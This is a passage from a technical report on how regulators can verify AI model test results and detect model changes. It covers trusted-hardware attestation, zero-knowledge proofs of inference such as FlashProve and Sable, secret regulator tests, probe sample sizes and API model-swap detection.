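A log protects a test result after the test, whereas attestation covers the test itself. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a language model for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

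1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that scores the answers.
2. The secure hardware starts up from a published software image and signs a statement of which image it loaded. The developer and the auditor both check the statement.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the secure hardware can read it.
4. The hardware runs the test and releases a single overall score. It signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.
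5. When people later use the model, the hardware checks that its hash matches the audited one and signs each answer.

A retrained model has a different hash, so the previous version's score can't be used for it. The auditor also takes part in every run, so it knows how many versions the developer has tried.

The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The secure hardware, rented from AWS, had no graphics processor (GPU), so they had to compress the model.

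| | Secure hardware, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours on the secure hardware and eight minutes on the GPU. The secure hardware cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the security features.

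Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the same size on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with built-in security features. Turning these features on reduced tokens per second by 15% when the GPU handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. Cost is therefore a weak objection for a model that fits on one GPU. Larger models need several GPUs, which the secure hardware did not support when Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper.

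AI companies have their own reasons to adopt attestation, because customers want proof that nobody else can read their prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. A regulator could check the same certificates, though it would have to trust the company that made the hardware. Somebody must also read the code, since a certificate shows which code ran but not whether it is any good.

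The certificate also has to cover everything that affects the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a hosted AI system includes the developer's hidden instructions, misuse filters, search tools and settings as well as the model. A certificate for the weights alone would miss a change like Fable 5's new filter, so a regulator should list the parts the hash must include.

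### Cryptographic proofs of a test result

A cryptographic proof replaces trust in a hardware maker with mathematics. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on a public test. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
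2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The usual decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware, and a proof needs one exact answer.
3. The model answers each test question, and the developer's software encodes every step of the calculation in polynomials. An error in one step changes the polynomials at almost every point.
4. The regulator's software checks a few random points, which is enough to catch an error almost every time. It doesn't need the weights.
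5. The regulator confirms that there is a proof for every question and calculates the score from the answers.

Until recently this was too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic and several academic partners built FlashProve, and Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai built Sable. The figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

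| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
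| Computing needed, compared with just running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Proofs take so much extra computing that a developer could hardly prove every answer it gives to customers, but it could prove its model's answers to a test. For 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would need about 80 minutes on one GPU, and the regulator could check the proofs in under two and a half hours. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after the prompt, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Sable proves whole replies, and at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, proving 500 of them would cost $32 and take about 13 hours.

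The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, which isn't quite the same as the original. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions' scores on a general knowledge test differed from the originals' by up to 1.6 percentage points. A difference that large would take up most of a 2-point non-inferiority margin, so the developer should either sell the version it tested or show separately how much the two versions differ.

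Solberg warns that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a developer's secret weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, and its partners proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But as Pogorelec notes, Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

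Similar methods could help verify how a developer retrained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each spot check on 512 tokens took 16 to 131 seconds to prove. A regulator could use such checks to see whether a developer followed the retraining steps in its change plan, but not whether the training data were suitable.

### Tests held by the regulator

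None of these methods establishes who chose the test questions. A regulator can write its own questions and keep them secret, as with the classified hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409. The regulator then sees every result, not only the best one.

The regulator can't easily keep its questions secret if it sends them to a model on the developer's computers, because the developer's records will then contain them. It could keep a bank of 5,000 questions, draw 500 at random for each update and retire them afterwards, but the bank would run out after ten updates unless experts kept writing replacements. Secure hardware like that used by Schnabl and colleagues would let the regulator reuse questions for longer, since the developer would see only the overall score. The regulator would still have to limit the number of attempts.

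A secret test can also be a bad test. If officials write mostly short, polite questions, they will make the same mistake as the developer in the opening example.

### Unannounced queries and how many a regulator needs

A regulator can also use the product as a customer would. This needs no help from the developer and covers the whole system, including filters and hidden instructions. To check a reported violation rate of p₀ when the true rate may be p₁, the number of independent random probes it needs is approximately

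n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α = 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct report to 5%, and z_β = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a reported rate of 1% and a true rate of 3%,

n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² / 0.02² ≈ 236

or about 240 probes. The regulator should expect two or three violations if the developer's figure is right and about seven if the true rate is 3%. The formula is slightly optimistic because violations come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 240 probes a 73% chance of detecting the gap, and it takes about 260 to reach 80%. Either number is small enough for a regulator to repeat the check after every major update, although it would be useless for harms that occur once in a million uses.

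The calculation assumes that the probes are a random sample of real use. Suppose 10% of real conversations are long, and the chatbot breaks the rule in 21% of long conversations and 1% of short ones. The overall rate is then 3%. The table shows what happens if the regulator's probes contain a different share of long conversations.

| Long conversations among the probes | Violation rate among the probes | Probes needed for 80% power |
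|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in real use | 3% | About 240 |
| 5% | 2% | About 790 |
| None | 1% | No number is enough |
| 20% | 5% | About 75, but the result overstates the true rate |

If none of the probes are long conversations, running 10,000 of them would only confirm the developer's 1% figure more precisely. Ten rewordings of the same question also give much less information than ten unrelated questions.

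The regulator could correct the mix if it knew how people used the product, but that information usually comes from the developer. To provide authentic data, software in secure hardware could draw a random sample from a signed log of conversations and report what share were long, without showing anyone the text. The sample would reflect actual use only if the log were complete.

The regulator and the developer also have to count violations the same way. If the regulator's judge, whether a person or a model, wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% will appear to have one of about 3%. A regulator should therefore have a second expert confirm each violation before it accuses the developer.

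### Can outsiders tell that a provider has replaced a model?

The GPT-4o update showed that a model can change while its name stays the same. More detailed labels are also a poor guide to whether a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI's service the same request 69,600 times between March and May 2026, under six model names, and recorded the code that the service returned to identify its setup. The service returned between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, including names with a fixed date. Many of these changes may have involved only hardware or routine software, so a gate that required a new test after each one would trigger tests continually.

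The alternative is to look for changes in the model's answers. Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that this often fails when the change is subtle. The classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy were right around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the answers worked for some larger models, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy.

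Replacing a model with a different one is easier to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed an identity test based on the style of the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. The paper stresses that a match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes may still change later. The study covers only resellers, so it isn't evidence that developers secretly replace models.

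*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each of the provider's answers is under that copy. It adjusts for differences in configuration, such as how much randomness the provider allows, and counts the answers that remain very improbable. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. Across 26 services that appeared to be running the advertised model, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote one in ten answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

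However, the detection rate was as low as zero when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. This matters for updates, because successive releases are often similar. *API-TAIL* also treats moderately compressed copies as legitimate, so it doesn't solve the problem that Cai and colleagues found. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which the developers of most frontier models keep secret.

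A regulator can look for changes in a closed model without identifying the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, which finds prompts on which a model is nearly undecided between two answers. Even a slight change to the model can alter its answers to these prompts, so B3IT repeats them and compares the answers over time. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's text output, and has been tried on 131 services from 34 providers. An alarm doesn't show whether the model became better or worse, but it would be a sensible trigger for repeating the safety tests, as long as the regulator also repeated them on a fixed schedule to catch changes that B3IT missed.

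### Privacy, trade secrets and staff

Unannounced queries raise few privacy problems because officials can invent the conversations. Logs of real use are more sensitive, but a developer can keep them and give the regulator only their hashes, then hand over the few entries that the regulator picks at random. Even the size of an encrypted record can reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) gives the example of a large record that suggests a medical scan or a long clinical note, and proposes making all evidence records the same size.

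Secure hardware and proofs like FlashProve's protect trade secrets by hiding the weights. But revealing less also limits what the regulator can learn about a failure. For example, an overall violation rate of 1% could consist of rude remarks or of dangerous advice about drug doses. The regulator and the developer could agree beforehand that the hardware will also report the rate for each type of violation, which would reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

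Schnabl and colleagues argue that attestation can shift the cost of audits from regulators, which have few resources, to developers. This is true of most of the computing costs, because the developer would pay for the secure hardware or for generating the proofs, and an ordinary server can check the proofs.

The work done by people is harder to shift to others. If an expert takes five minutes to judge a conversation, 240 probes take 20 hours. Checking 50 products every month would take 1,000 hours, or the full-time work of six or seven experts, not counting the time needed to write new questions, read the attested code or investigate alarms. An AI judge could reduce this time but not eliminate it. A regulator with a small staff would do better to check a few randomly chosen products properly each month than to collect signed data from all of them and have no time to examine it.
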